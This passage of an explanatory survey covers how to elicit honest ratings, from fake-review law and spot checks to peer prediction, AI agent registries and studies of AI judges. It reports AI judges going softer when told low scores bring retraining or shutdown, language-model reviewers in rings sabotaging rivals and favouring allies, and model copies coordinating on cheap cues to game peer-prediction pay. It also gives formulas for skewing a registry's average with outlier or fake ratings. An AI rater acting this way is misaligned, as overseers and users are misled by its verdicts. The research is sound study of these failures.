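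Noise also makes effort more expensive to motivate. Xu and colleagues show that in a simple contest between two raters, the prize needed is inversely proportional to the correlation between scores and report quality, so halving the correlation doubles the prize.

### Verified purchases and the law against fake reviews

Fake raters need a different remedy, because they have no honest experience to report. eBay's first system, in 1996, let any member rate any other. In 1999 or 2000, eBay stopped accepting ratings that were not tied to a transaction, according to Bolton and colleagues. This rule keeps out people who never bought anything, but not sellers who buy from themselves. If the marketplace takes a 10% commission on a 50-dollar item, each fake sale costs the seller about 5 dollars plus postage. Requiring a transaction also doesn't stop real buyers from giving inaccurate ratings because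 they are kind, lazy or bribed.

The law can make fake reviews much riskier. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) reports that a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule carries penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The spot-check inequality applies here too. If a fake review brings a seller $50 in profit, the expected penalty at that maximum exceeds the profit once the chance of being penalized is above about 0.1%. Whether the chance is that high depends on enforcement. In October 2026 the FTC took action against Digital Forensics Corporation, accusing it of defrauding customers with false promises of help against sextortion and with deceptive reviews, and a federal court halted the company. But that case involves an alleged fraud worth millions, so it is weak evidence of the risk for a small shop that buys ten reviews.

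### Which remedy suits which market?

If raters mainly fear retaliation, changing the procedure works better because it takes little effort and doesn't require knowing the truth. One-sided ratings suit markets where sellers take few risks with buyers, as on eBay, where buyers pay first. Revealing both ratings at the same time is better when both sides need protection, as when an Airbnb host lets a stranger into their home.

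Spot checks handle bribes and laziness better than peer scoring if somebody can find out what happened in a particular trade at a reasonable cost. Suppose the center checks 5% of ratings and pays a 100-dollar prize for passing a perfect check. The prizes cost an average of 5 dollars per rating, which is enough to offset a 5-dollar gain from lying. The cheapest peer-prediction payments cost about 7 dollars per rating, so spot checks are cheaper if each inspection costs less than 40 dollars. With a 500-dollar prize and a 1% rate, an inspection could cost up to 200 dollars, provided raters believe in such a rare prize. Peer-prediction payments can also become more expensive as a seller's record grows, while spot checks don't.

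Peer scoring works better when there is nothing to check, as with matters of taste, or when inspection costs too much. It also needs many independent raters, no easy signal that they could all use instead of examining the item, and no party that controls a large share of the accounts. A center that can make only a few checks could use peer scores to decide which ratings to inspect. Gao and colleagues suggest that choosing checks based on the reports might catch a crowd of lazy raters with fewer checks, but their proof covers only random checks.

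## How honestly do AI agents rate other AI agents?

AI agents often rate other AI agents too favorably, but much of this looks like poor judgment rather than dishonesty. There is also some evidence of dishonesty. In a few experiments, agents changed their verdicts when researchers altered only the consequences of a rating or the rater's ties to other agents.

AI agents' ratings of other agents already matter in two settings. Developers use language models as judges to label another model's output safe or unsafe, or to score it. They use the results to rank models, decide which ones to release and train new ones. Online registries collect ratings of agents that sell services, so that other agents can decide which ones to hire.

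### Registries for trading agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for such registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed one registry for agents' identities, one for feedback from clients, and one for independent checks of an agent's work, such as running the same job again. An agent that accepted a task also authorized the client to rate it afterward. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site required a signed authorization from the rated agent's owner or operator, and limited scores to between 0 and 100. Requiring authorization would have kept strangers from rating an agent, but its owner could still have authorized fake clients.

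The feedback registry that went live in January 2026 has neither rule. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that anyone can rate an agent except its owner and authorized operators, and that raters don't have to prove they ever dealt with it. Owners can get around the ban by opening a new account. The standard leaves the filtering of fake raters to outside services.

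Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as likely Sybil accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
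| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The flagged accounts traced back to the same original source of funds. This suggests that they may be connected, but a platform that funds wallets for unrelated users could produce the same pattern. Other signs point to automated rating. Groups of accounts worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels, and one account on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

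Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

The registry's summary function takes a plain average and accepts numbers as large as $10^{38}$, so a single rating can move a score anywhere. If an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, one more rating of

$$(n+1)\,\tau - n\,m$$

changes the average to $\tau$. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would stop this attack, but an owner could still raise the average to $\tau$ with

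$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n\,(\tau - m)}{100 - \tau} \right\rceil$$

perfect scores. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two of them to reach 90, which costs about half a cent on Base. The median agent needs only one.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average, limiting the influence of accounts with the same funder, and requiring each rating to refer to a payment or a verified task. Like eBay's transaction rule, the payment rule wouldn't stop owners from buying from themselves. Doing so would cost them little, since the median payment total was about 70 cents among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace. Independent checks would be harder to fake, but nobody had deployed the registry for them on these blockchains by May.

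The registries have grown since then, but still have few raters per agent. By about the start of December 2026, the data firm ASPERN had counted 911,582 ratings, 34% of them from ten addresses. Of the 236,802 agents with any ratings, 92% had exactly one rater, so peer prediction has no reference rater for those agents.

These figures show how easily someone can fake a reputation, but they show little about how honest AI raters are. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that agents registered on Ethereum had rarely rated one another by June 9, 2026. Most ratings came from ordinary accounts, which a person or a program can operate, and about 95% of agents had no client on record. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026) likewise describes many registrations but little sign of working agents.

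Other registries collect more evidence. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents Cairn, a platform where agents look up a tool or data source before using it and afterwards submit a rating with evidence. Cairn gives older ratings less weight. Chard tested it against simulated liars and colluders, so the results show how well it handles dishonest agents but not how common they are.

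### How to test whether an AI rater is honest

Nobody can observe an AI agent's signal directly, but researchers can ask for a rating of the same item twice, and change only who benefits or what will happen as a result. An honest rater should give the same verdict both times. Write $v_i = 1$ if the rater complains about item $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Over $N$ items, the average shift is

$$\Delta V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(v_i^{\text{stakes}} - v_i^{\text{neutral}}\big).$$

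Suppose an AI judge wrongly passes 30% of failed jobs when nothing is at stake. If it still passes 30% when a complaint would make the other agent lose a contract, it is a poor judge, but this test provides no evidence that it is dishonest. If it passes 40%, poor judgment can't explain the extra 10 percentage points, because the jobs are no harder to judge.

A shift in verdicts doesn't prove that the model was trying to deceive anyone. Any extra text in a prompt can change a model's answers, so a careful study also needs a control prompt with irrelevant text of similar length. Higher stakes can also justify requiring more evidence before complaining. Asking for the probability that the job failed, instead of a yes or no, would help to separate such caution from misreporting. The test can't detect a rater that always flatters, because its verdicts never shift.

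### Mistakes without a motive

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI judges can tell whether another agent has completed a task on a computer or phone. Human annotators labeled 1,019 recorded attempts, of which 43% had succeeded. The researchers then asked 27 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to judge the attempts.

Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and among the strongest judges by about two to one. Part of this imbalance is because the set contained more failures than successes, so judges had more chances to accept wrongly. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge at 89.7%, accepted 11.1% of the failed attempts and rejected 8.9% of the successful ones, so it was only slightly lenient. The weakest judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, accepted more than half of the failures and rejected almost none of the successes.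 A few models, such as GPT-5.2, were too strict.

The judges seem to have relied too heavily on the rated agent's own account. They saw its last few screenshots and a written record of its reasoning and actions. Using different screenshots changed 5% to 7% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the same judge with some randomness. Removing the written record changed 22.7%. An agent that announces success after failing can therefore mislead a judge even when the screenshots show the failure. On 284 especially hard attempts, 70% of them failures, the best judge was right 69.7% of the time, no better than always answering "failed."

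Sun and colleagues gave the judges no stake in the result, so the findings are evidence of inability rather than dishonesty. If a center pays for ratings, larger payments might get a dishonest rater to report what it saw, but they can't help a rater that has misread the evidence. Letting the judges reason more improved the weaker ones by a few points and the strongest ones hardly at all.

### Softer verdicts when the rated model has something to lose

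Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran a test of the kind described above in *Context Over Content*. They collected 1,520 responses to harmful requests and ordinary questions. The responses included safe answers, refusals, openly harmful answers, and borderline ones, such as a factual account of dangerous chemical reactions that left out the safety warnings. Three judge models each labeled every response safe or unsafe under four prompts, which gave 18,240 judgments.

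The neutral prompt only told the judge that it was a helpful assistant. The others added that models with low scores would undergo retraining, that models with low scores would be shut down for good, or that models with high scores would go into use by millions of people. These are the shares of borderline responses that the judges called unsafe on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests:

| Judge | Neutral | Retraining | Shutdown | Wider use |
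|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

All nine shifts are toward leniency. The largest, 9.8 percentage points, means that the judge caught about 30% fewer of the responses it had called unsafe under the neutral prompt. (DeepSeek-V3 shifted by 12.5 points on flawed answers to ordinary questions, but there were only 80 of those.)

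The effect was much weaker on WildGuard, a second set of harmful requests. Gupta and colleagues report an average shift of about 3 points over both sets, but their detailed results average only 1.6 points, with 2.7 on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard. Verdicts became more lenient in 46 of the 72 comparisons and stricter in 16, and stayed the same in 10. On WildGuard's borderline responses, Qwen2.5-72B never became more lenient and was slightly stricter under two of the three prompts.

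The researchers expected the prospect of wider use to make judges stricter, since an unsafe model would reach more people. The judges became more lenient instead, which the researchers call a paradox. Favoritism toward the rated model could explain this, because a high score helps that model under all three prompts. But the study had no control prompt with irrelevant text, so the judges may simply have reacted to the longer prompt. A prompt in which high scores *harm* the rated model would help to decide between these explanations. Judges that favor the rated model should then become stricter, while judges that react to extra text should become more lenient, as before.

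One of the three judges, DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gupta and colleagues searched this reasoning for keywords in 4,560 judgments and found no mention of the consequences. If that is right, someone who reads the reasoning to check for bias would miss it. But a count of zero is odd, because the keywords included "consequence," "production" and "permanently," which would probably appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful content. The search may have missed some of the text, so this result needs a second check.

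All three judges are open models from before 2026, and the study included none of the leading commercial models. It gives reasonable evidence that mentioning consequences can make a judge's verdicts more lenient, but it doesn't establish why, or whether current models do the same.

### Do models favor themselves?

*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models rate one another in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and scored every answer from 1 to 10. The study repeated the scoring with the models' names visible or hidden, and with the answers in fixed or random order.

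Most models gave their own answers higher scores than the other models did, even with the names hidden, but for several the difference was close to zero or negative. The higher scores could have causes other than deliberate favoritism. A model that scores every answer generously will also score its own generously. A model may also give higher scores to the style it writes in, or miss an error because it made the same one when answering. Margalit and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and the models had nothing to gain from a high score.

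Showing the judges the models' names comes closer to the honesty test, because the answers stayed the same. It raised some models' scores and lowered others'. The judges' task was to score the answer and not its author, although an honest rater might have a reason to use the name, as a buyer might give a reputable seller the benefit of the doubt. Order also seemed to matter. One model scored 0.39 points higher when its answers always came first than when the order was random. Only that model was always placed first, so the figure may not apply to others.

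Despite these biases, the scores were informative. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the scores models gave each other had a correlation of 0.90 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the scores they gave themselves. On math problems, the correlation for the scores they gave each other was 0.87. A center can therefore learn a good deal from AI raters with no stake in the result if it ignores self-ratings, hides names and shuffles the order. Those precautions wouldn't stop an agent with a stake from rating dishonestly, and it could still favor an ally whose style it recognized.

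### Seeing what other agents think

AI raters may also be influenced by other agents' opinions, as human raters can be. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had judges rate the same answer with and without seeing what six other people had supposedly answered. The judges did not see the others' ratings.

As a judge on TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when all six others had given the correct answer and lower ratings when all six had given the same wrong one. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no pattern. The analysis didn't take into account whether the answer under review agreed with the six others, so these results aren't clear evidence of conformity. They aren't clear evidence of dishonesty either, because others' answers are information about what is true, and an honest judge that is unsure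 may have good reason to change its rating in response.

Conformity was easier to see when the models answered questions themselves. The four smaller models first answered alone, then again after seeing the six opinions. A separate program estimated how strongly each answer supported a particular false claim. On TruthfulQA, that estimate averaged 14.2% without the opinions, 32.6% when all six people made the false claim, and 9.0% when all six were right. Wrong opinions therefore shifted the estimate more than correct ones did.

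The same four models were also poor at recognizing correct answers. They gave a high rating of 4 or 5 to 73.3% of answers known to be correct, compared with 97.5% when the researchers showed them the correct answer. Raters this unsure have a strong reason to rely on the earlier ratings that public registries show them. This is another reason for a center to hide other ratings until a rater has submitted its own.

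### Sabotage on behalf of a group

Raters in a marketplace may compete with the agents they rate, or share an owner with them. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a scientific conference where researchers review each other's papers and only the best-rated papers get in. In some versions, low scores also limit how many papers an author may submit next time. A reviewer can therefore gain by giving a rival a bad score.

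In a simulation of peer review, language models played 50 researchers over ten rounds, including two rings of five whose members could give each other top scores. When reviewing a rival's paper, a researcher could submit either the honest score or a score two levels lower. An audit caught 1% of false reviews, and researchers who were caught couldn't submit papers for two rounds. The simulation gave reviewers the honest score, so an inability to judge papers can't explain the false scores.

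The researchers ran 90 such conferences with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash. At first they told ring members to maximize the whole ring's accepted papers, which gives members a reason to sabotage outsiders. When a reviewer gets a rival's paper rejected, a paper that would have been rejected takes its place, and the reviewer can't choose which. If a reviewer has $q$ of the $Q$ papers that might move up, the expected gain is $q/Q$. In a ring of five with $q$ such papers each, a member who counts the whole ring's papers expects to gain $5q/Q$, at the same risk of an audit.

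To see whether this larger gain was the only reason, Li and colleagues ran the simulation again and told ring members to count only their own papers. They also calculated what a reviewer who simply maximized its payoff would do. The table shows how often reviewers sabotaged a rival when they had the chance, with a fixed limit on submissions:

| Reviewer | Goal of ring members | Ring members | Other reviewers |
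|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | The ring's papers | 75% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Own papers only | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | The ring's papers | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | Own papers only | 26% | 15% |
| Payoff model | Own papers only | 14% | 17% |

Ring members sabotaged outsiders less often once their goal no longer included the ring, but still much more often than other reviewers did. The payoff model shows no such difference. Membership alone seems to have made the language models more likely to sabotage outsiders, which fits earlier findings that such models favor their own group. Ring members also gave their allies the top score in at least 83% of cases.

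Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence about dishonesty, because the honest score was available and the researchers varied the raters' goals and group ties. It also used recent models, but both are smaller, cheaper versions, and stronger models may behave differently. The prompt listed sabotage as an option, so we don't know how often agents would come up with it unprompted. Being in a ring may also have acted as an implicit instruction to play as a team, whatever the models' stated goal.

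Group loyalty would make honest ratings more expensive. In the seller example, a rater who also cares about a 5-dollar gain for each of four allies is tempted by 25 dollars instead of 5, so the payments must be five times as large. The center also can't work out the right amount from the goal an owner has given an agent, because both models kept favoring their ring after the researchers told them to count only their own papers.

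## What happens when raters share the same errors and shortcuts?

Two raters may agree about a seller because both saw how good the seller was, or because both noticed the same attractive photos, learned the same misconception or run on the same AI model. Peer-based scores reward all of these alike, because they depend only on how well one rater's report predicts another's. They favor the truth only if nothing besides the seller's quality links the reports. The seller example has met this condition so far, since buyers' experiences are independent once the seller's type is fixed. AI raters are more likely to violate the condition, because they often read the same record of a job and learned from much of the same text.

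### A cue that pays better than looking

Raters may share a cue that takes no effort to read but is a poor guide to quality. Suppose that half of the good sellers and half of the poor ones have a polished listing, and that raters report "satisfied" for those and "dissatisfied" for the rest. As in the earlier example with used goods, Correlated Agreement pays raters their rate of agreement about the same seller minus their rate of agreement about different sellers. They therefore get $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for reporting on the listing, compared with 0.08 for examining their trades.

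A few such raters are enough to tempt the others. If a share $f$ of the reference raters go by the listing and the rest are honest, a rater earns $0.5f$ on average by also going by the listing and $0.08(1-f)$ by examining the trade. Going by the listing therefore pays better once

$$f > \frac{0.08}{0.58} \approx 0.14.$$

If the center multiplies the payments by 25 dollars and examining a trade takes a dollar's worth of time, about 7% is enough.

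Honest mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose AI raters examine every trade, but for a fifth of sellers something misleading, such as a confident delivery message, leads them all to the same verdict. This verdict is unrelated to quality and is favorable half the time. The raters agree about the same seller with probability $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.625 = 0.70$ and about different sellers with probability 0.53. They earn the difference, 0.17, which is twice as much as raters who make no such mistake. If only one rater isn't fooled, that rater earns 0.06.

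Gao and colleagues consider schemes that use only raters' reports, without information about how the raters' signals are distributed. They prove that for every such scheme, there are settings in which all raters can earn more by reporting something other than what the center wants to know.

As with inverted reports, the reason is that two markets can produce identical data. Suppose each seller in a second market delivers a digital file that is equally likely to work for every buyer or fail for every buyer. Half of the sellers give buyers a friendly greeting 85% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, whether or not their file works. Honest reports in this market look the same as listing-based reports in the first, and greeting-based reports in this market look the same as honest reports in the first, so no formula can favor honesty in both.

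A center that knows more about honest reports can sometimes detect when raters are using the cue. In the seller example, honest buyers disagree 37.5% of the time, so buyers who never disagree are clearly not describing their trades. But careful AI raters who all judge the same recorded job should rarely disagree, so the center can't use this test on them.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

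Language models give the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on a second set of questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

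In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether a poll of models can replace checking the answer. Five open models answered yes-or-no questions 25 times each. None of the five methods for combining the answers, including majority voting, was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On questions about events after the models' training, all five methods did no better than chance.

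One of the five was Prelec's "surprisingly popular" rule. It needs a minority of raters who know the right answer and can predict the majority's mistake, and groups of models rarely include such a minority. On 35 expert-level questions, the answer the rule rejected was correct 80% of the time. The models were also better at predicting other models' answers than at recognizing the truth, which is a problem for any scheme that rewards raters for predicting each other.

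*LLMs as a Jury* (2026), however, found that agreement among different models can select answers to reasoning problems better than a model trained to check each step. In six cases, four models agreed on an answer that didn't match the answer key. Two were marking errors, and the other four came from shared conventions, such as giving an energy per mole when the key gave it per gram. Agreement is useful when the models make different mistakes, such as slips in arithmetic, but misleading when they share a misconception.

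### Copies that coordinate without talking

Many AI raters may run on the same model, and these copies can coordinate without communicating. Copies with the same instructions reason in much the same way, so if one concludes that going by the listing earns the highest reward, the others probably will too. This weakens the usual guarantee that no rater gains by deviating alone, because copies tend to deviate together. The center has to ask which pattern of reports earns the whole group the most, which in the example is going by the listing.

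Even different models can coordinate in this way to some extent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, though there was no right answer. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35 (0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement). If the four letters were equally common, a pair with a kappa of 0.35 would earn $0.35 \times 0.75 \approx 0.26$ under a scheme that subtracts chance agreement, which is three times what honest raters earn in the seller example.

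Models that reason before answering may be especially prone to sharing errors. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that hiding the other models' answers barely reduced agreement among such models on a classic puzzle. On an altered version of the puzzle, they still agreed, mostly on a wrong answer.

Making a model's answers more random doesn't make copies of the model independent raters. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0.7 to 1.0, and a model's most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors in rough numerical estimates. On three of its four data sets, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6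 for answers from two different models.

Mytsyk and colleagues use samples from one model as the raters. They point out that these raters automatically share a prior, as the Bayesian truth serum requires. But the raters' honest reports reveal the model's belief, which may be wrong. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of that belief without bringing it closer to the truth.

### Raters from different model families

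Using models from different companies doesn't stop raters from judging by the listing, because any capable model can recognize a polished listing. Diversity can help only with errors and habits specific to one family of models, and few errors and habits seem to be.

A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average verdict is about as precise as that of

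$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced this to 1.9, and the three pairs with the most similar errors each came from different families.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on 400 pairs of responses, where the judge had to pick the better one:

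| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models from different companies were the most accurate and the least independent. Part of that correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate judges are all marked wrong on the items where the key is wrong.

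The errors of a leading model and a small open one correlated at only 0.07, so mixing strong and weak models brings more independence than mixing models from different companies. However, the 11 judges together did slightly worse here than the three leading models alone, although they did better on a second set about safety (71.3% compared with 68.0%). Weak reference raters also make peer scoring more expensive. If a reference rater misjudges 34% of trades at random, an honest rater scored against it earns 0.026 instead of 0.08, so the center has to triple the payments to make up the difference.

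Models can also all fail on the same questions even when their average correlation is low. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on 3.3% of 480 questions, far more than their average correlation implied. The gap remained when the comparison included only one model per company.

### People as reference raters

Scoring AI raters against honest human buyers solves the problem in the example. The buyers report on their trades, so an AI rater that goes by the listing earns zero and an honest one earns 0.08. But if the center also uses other AI raters as references, and they go by the listing, people must supply most of the reference reports. With a share $h$ of human references, honesty pays better only if

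$$0.08\,h > 0.5\,(1-h), \quad\text{so}\quad h > 0.86.$$

The center needs far fewer people if it compares AI raters only with people and pays a flat amount for all other ratings. Rating honestly then earns more than going by the listing for any $h$ above zero, but a smaller share of human reports requires larger payments, as with spot checks.

People seem to share fewer errors than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. That comparison favors people somewhat, because the majority of human annotators defined the correct answer. People can also rely on a polished listing, and if they have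 a chatbot write their reports, the models' shared errors would return.

### Paying only for what a summary leaves out

If the center knows about a cue, it can stop rewarding it by comparing only sellers with the same kind of listing, as it could with used goods. Raters who go by the listing then earn $1 - 1 = 0$, while honest raters still earn 0.08 if the cue is unrelated to quality. If the cue is related to quality, honest raters earn slightly less. For example, if 70% of good sellers and 30% of poor ones had polished listings, honest raters would earn 0.067, because the center would no longer pay for information already available from the listing.

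In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) let raters report the low-effort signals themselves. They assume that careful raters know what careless ones would say. A student grading an essay could give both a grade and the grade that someone would give after checking only the grammar. The center can then pay for the information that the careful grade adds to the grammar-only one.

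Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, brought this idea to written reviews. They don't ask for extra reports, because the center can use a summary that everyone can read, such as a paper's abstract. Written reviews vary too much for a center to tabulate how often each one occurs, so a language model makes the forecast that Bayes' rule provided in the original peer-prediction method. It reads the first rater's review $x_i$ and calculates how probable the second rater's review $x_j$ is, word by word. The logarithm of that probability is the first rater's score. In the version with a summary $\theta$, the model reads that too, and the score is

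$$\log \Pr(x_j \mid x_i, \theta).$$

A review that only restates the abstract doesn't improve this forecast, so it should earn no more than an irrelevant one. If the model's forecasts were exact, reviewing carefully and honestly would be an equilibrium. Reviewers who did so would earn more than those who didn't read the paper, and the difference would be the mutual information between the two reviews given the summary. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that accurate forecasts are a strong assumption.

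Their experiments used reviews of 1,000 restaurants on Yelp and of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020, when AI-written reviews were rare. They took two reviews of the same item and made one of them worse, for example by deleting every other sentence or swapping in a review of something else. The average score fell in every test. For the papers, they also replaced one human review with an AI-written one. These are the average falls in score, measured in standard deviations of the change:

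| Replacement review | Score without the abstract | Score with the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Including the abstract more than doubled the gap between human reviews and GPT-4's, but single scores remained unreliable. The changes roughly followed a normal distribution, which implies that the human review scored higher than GPT-4's in about 64% of comparisons with the abstract and 56% without it.

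In these tests, the reference review always came from a person. If both reviewers submitted AI-written text, each review would help predict the other, because models habitually raise some of the same points that aren't in the abstract. Lu and colleagues didn't test this, and they leave more sophisticated manipulation to later work. Models have also improved a lot since GPT-4, so a low score for an AI-written review is no longer clear evidence that the scheme works.

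A summary also removes the reward only for relying on the cues it contains. If half of the sellers have many photos and the summary doesn't mention photos, raters can base their ratings on the number of photos and earn 0.5 again.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply a similar score to language models' answers. An answer $A_s$ earns

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t),$$

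which measures how much it helps a separate model predict another participant's answer $A_t$. They prove that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium if everyone shares a prior. If priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium, provided that there are many participants and predicting models with a representative range of priors.

These proofs assume that each participant has a single private answer and no lower-effort signal to report instead. Gao and colleagues criticize this assumption in earlier work. The score also doesn't condition on a summary of what the participants have in common, so two models with the same misconception score higher because their answers help to predict each other. A larger pool doesn't correct an error that all its members share, and in the training experiment the participants were four copies of one model.

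## Can AI raters be trained or paid to report honestly?

Training can make some small AI models answer factual questions more honestly. In two experiments from 2026, training with peer scores undid most of the damage from teaching one model to deceive, and made another much less likely to give in to a user's opinion. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether training also makes an agent rate a counterpart honestly when the agent would benefit from a false rating. Promising a model payoffs in its prompt can also change its reports, but in the clearest case this made the reports false.

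### Three ways a score can act on an AI rater

People care about a score because it brings them money or status. A center can't assume the same of an AI model, but a score can still affect the model in three ways.

A developer can use the score as a training reward. The developer has the model answer many questions, scores the answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model doesn't need to have goals or be told that a score exists. But the center can do this only with models it controls, such as its own AI judges, not with the agents that traders bring to a marketplace. Training also reinforces whatever scores best, so the method fails if dishonest reports score better than honest ones.

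A center can also use scores to decide how much weight to give each rater's reports, or whom to exclude. This works as a filter even if the agent has no goals, but it creates an incentive only if someone wants to keep the influence or the income. That is usually the agent's owner, who can switch to another model or rewrite the agent's instructions. The owner also receives any money paid, so the theory in earlier sections applies more directly to owners than to their agents.

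A filter is only as good as the score it uses. *Online Learning Using Only Peer Prediction* (2019), which studies how to find the best forecasters when the outcomes mostly stay unknown, warns that comparing each forecast with the majority opinion favors forecasters who are good at predicting the majority. The seller example has a similar problem. Two honest raters agree 62.5% of the time, while a rater who always reports "satisfied" agrees with an honest one 65% of the time. A center that gave more influence to raters who agree with others would therefore favor the rater who reports "satisfied" without checking.

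Exclusion causes another problem. Under peer prediction, honesty gives the best *average* score, but it may not give the best chance of passing a cutoff. Suppose the center uses the logarithmic rule and discards any rating that scores below −0.5. An honest complaint scores −0.62 or −0.77 and always fails, while a dissatisfied rater who gives false praise passes 54% of the time. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* finds that no earlier scheme naturally rules out such problems without strong assumptions. Averaging many scores before applying the cutoff helps, but many raters have given only a few ratings.

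Finally, the center can promise in the prompt that honest ratings will earn more. This is easy and works with other people's agents, but it assumes that the model acts on stated payoffs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that it is hard to justify assuming any particular goal for a language model, and hard to make a simulated incentive credible to one.

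### Do raters who learn from their scores become honest?

A proof that honesty is an equilibrium shows that honest raters have no reason to change, but not that dishonest ones would become honest. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, study two raters who rate one item after another and adjust their strategies as they go. The center uses a sequential form of the Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme. If $x_t$ is a rater's report on item $t$ and $y_t$ the other rater's, the first rater earns

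$$\mathbf{1}[x_t = y_t] - \mathbf{1}[x_t = y_{t-1}].$$

Each rater can be honest, invert every report, always report "satisfied" or always report "dissatisfied."

A common standard for a good learner is "no regret," which means that its average payment comes close to what the best single strategy would have earned. Feng and colleagues prove that, under any scheme whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent reports, two raters can meet this standard while following a sequence of reports that ignores the items.

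The result is better for learners that keep a running total of what each strategy would have earned and almost always choose a strategy once its total is far enough ahead. Under some technical conditions, two such raters end up either both reporting honestly or both inverting their reports.

Constant praise can't build up a lead. A rater who always reports "satisfied" earns 1 when the other rater switches to "satisfied" and loses 1 when the other switches back, so the total stays between −1 and 1. The totals for honesty and inversion add to zero, so one rises as the other falls. Once honesty is well ahead for both raters, they choose it more often, which increases its lead.

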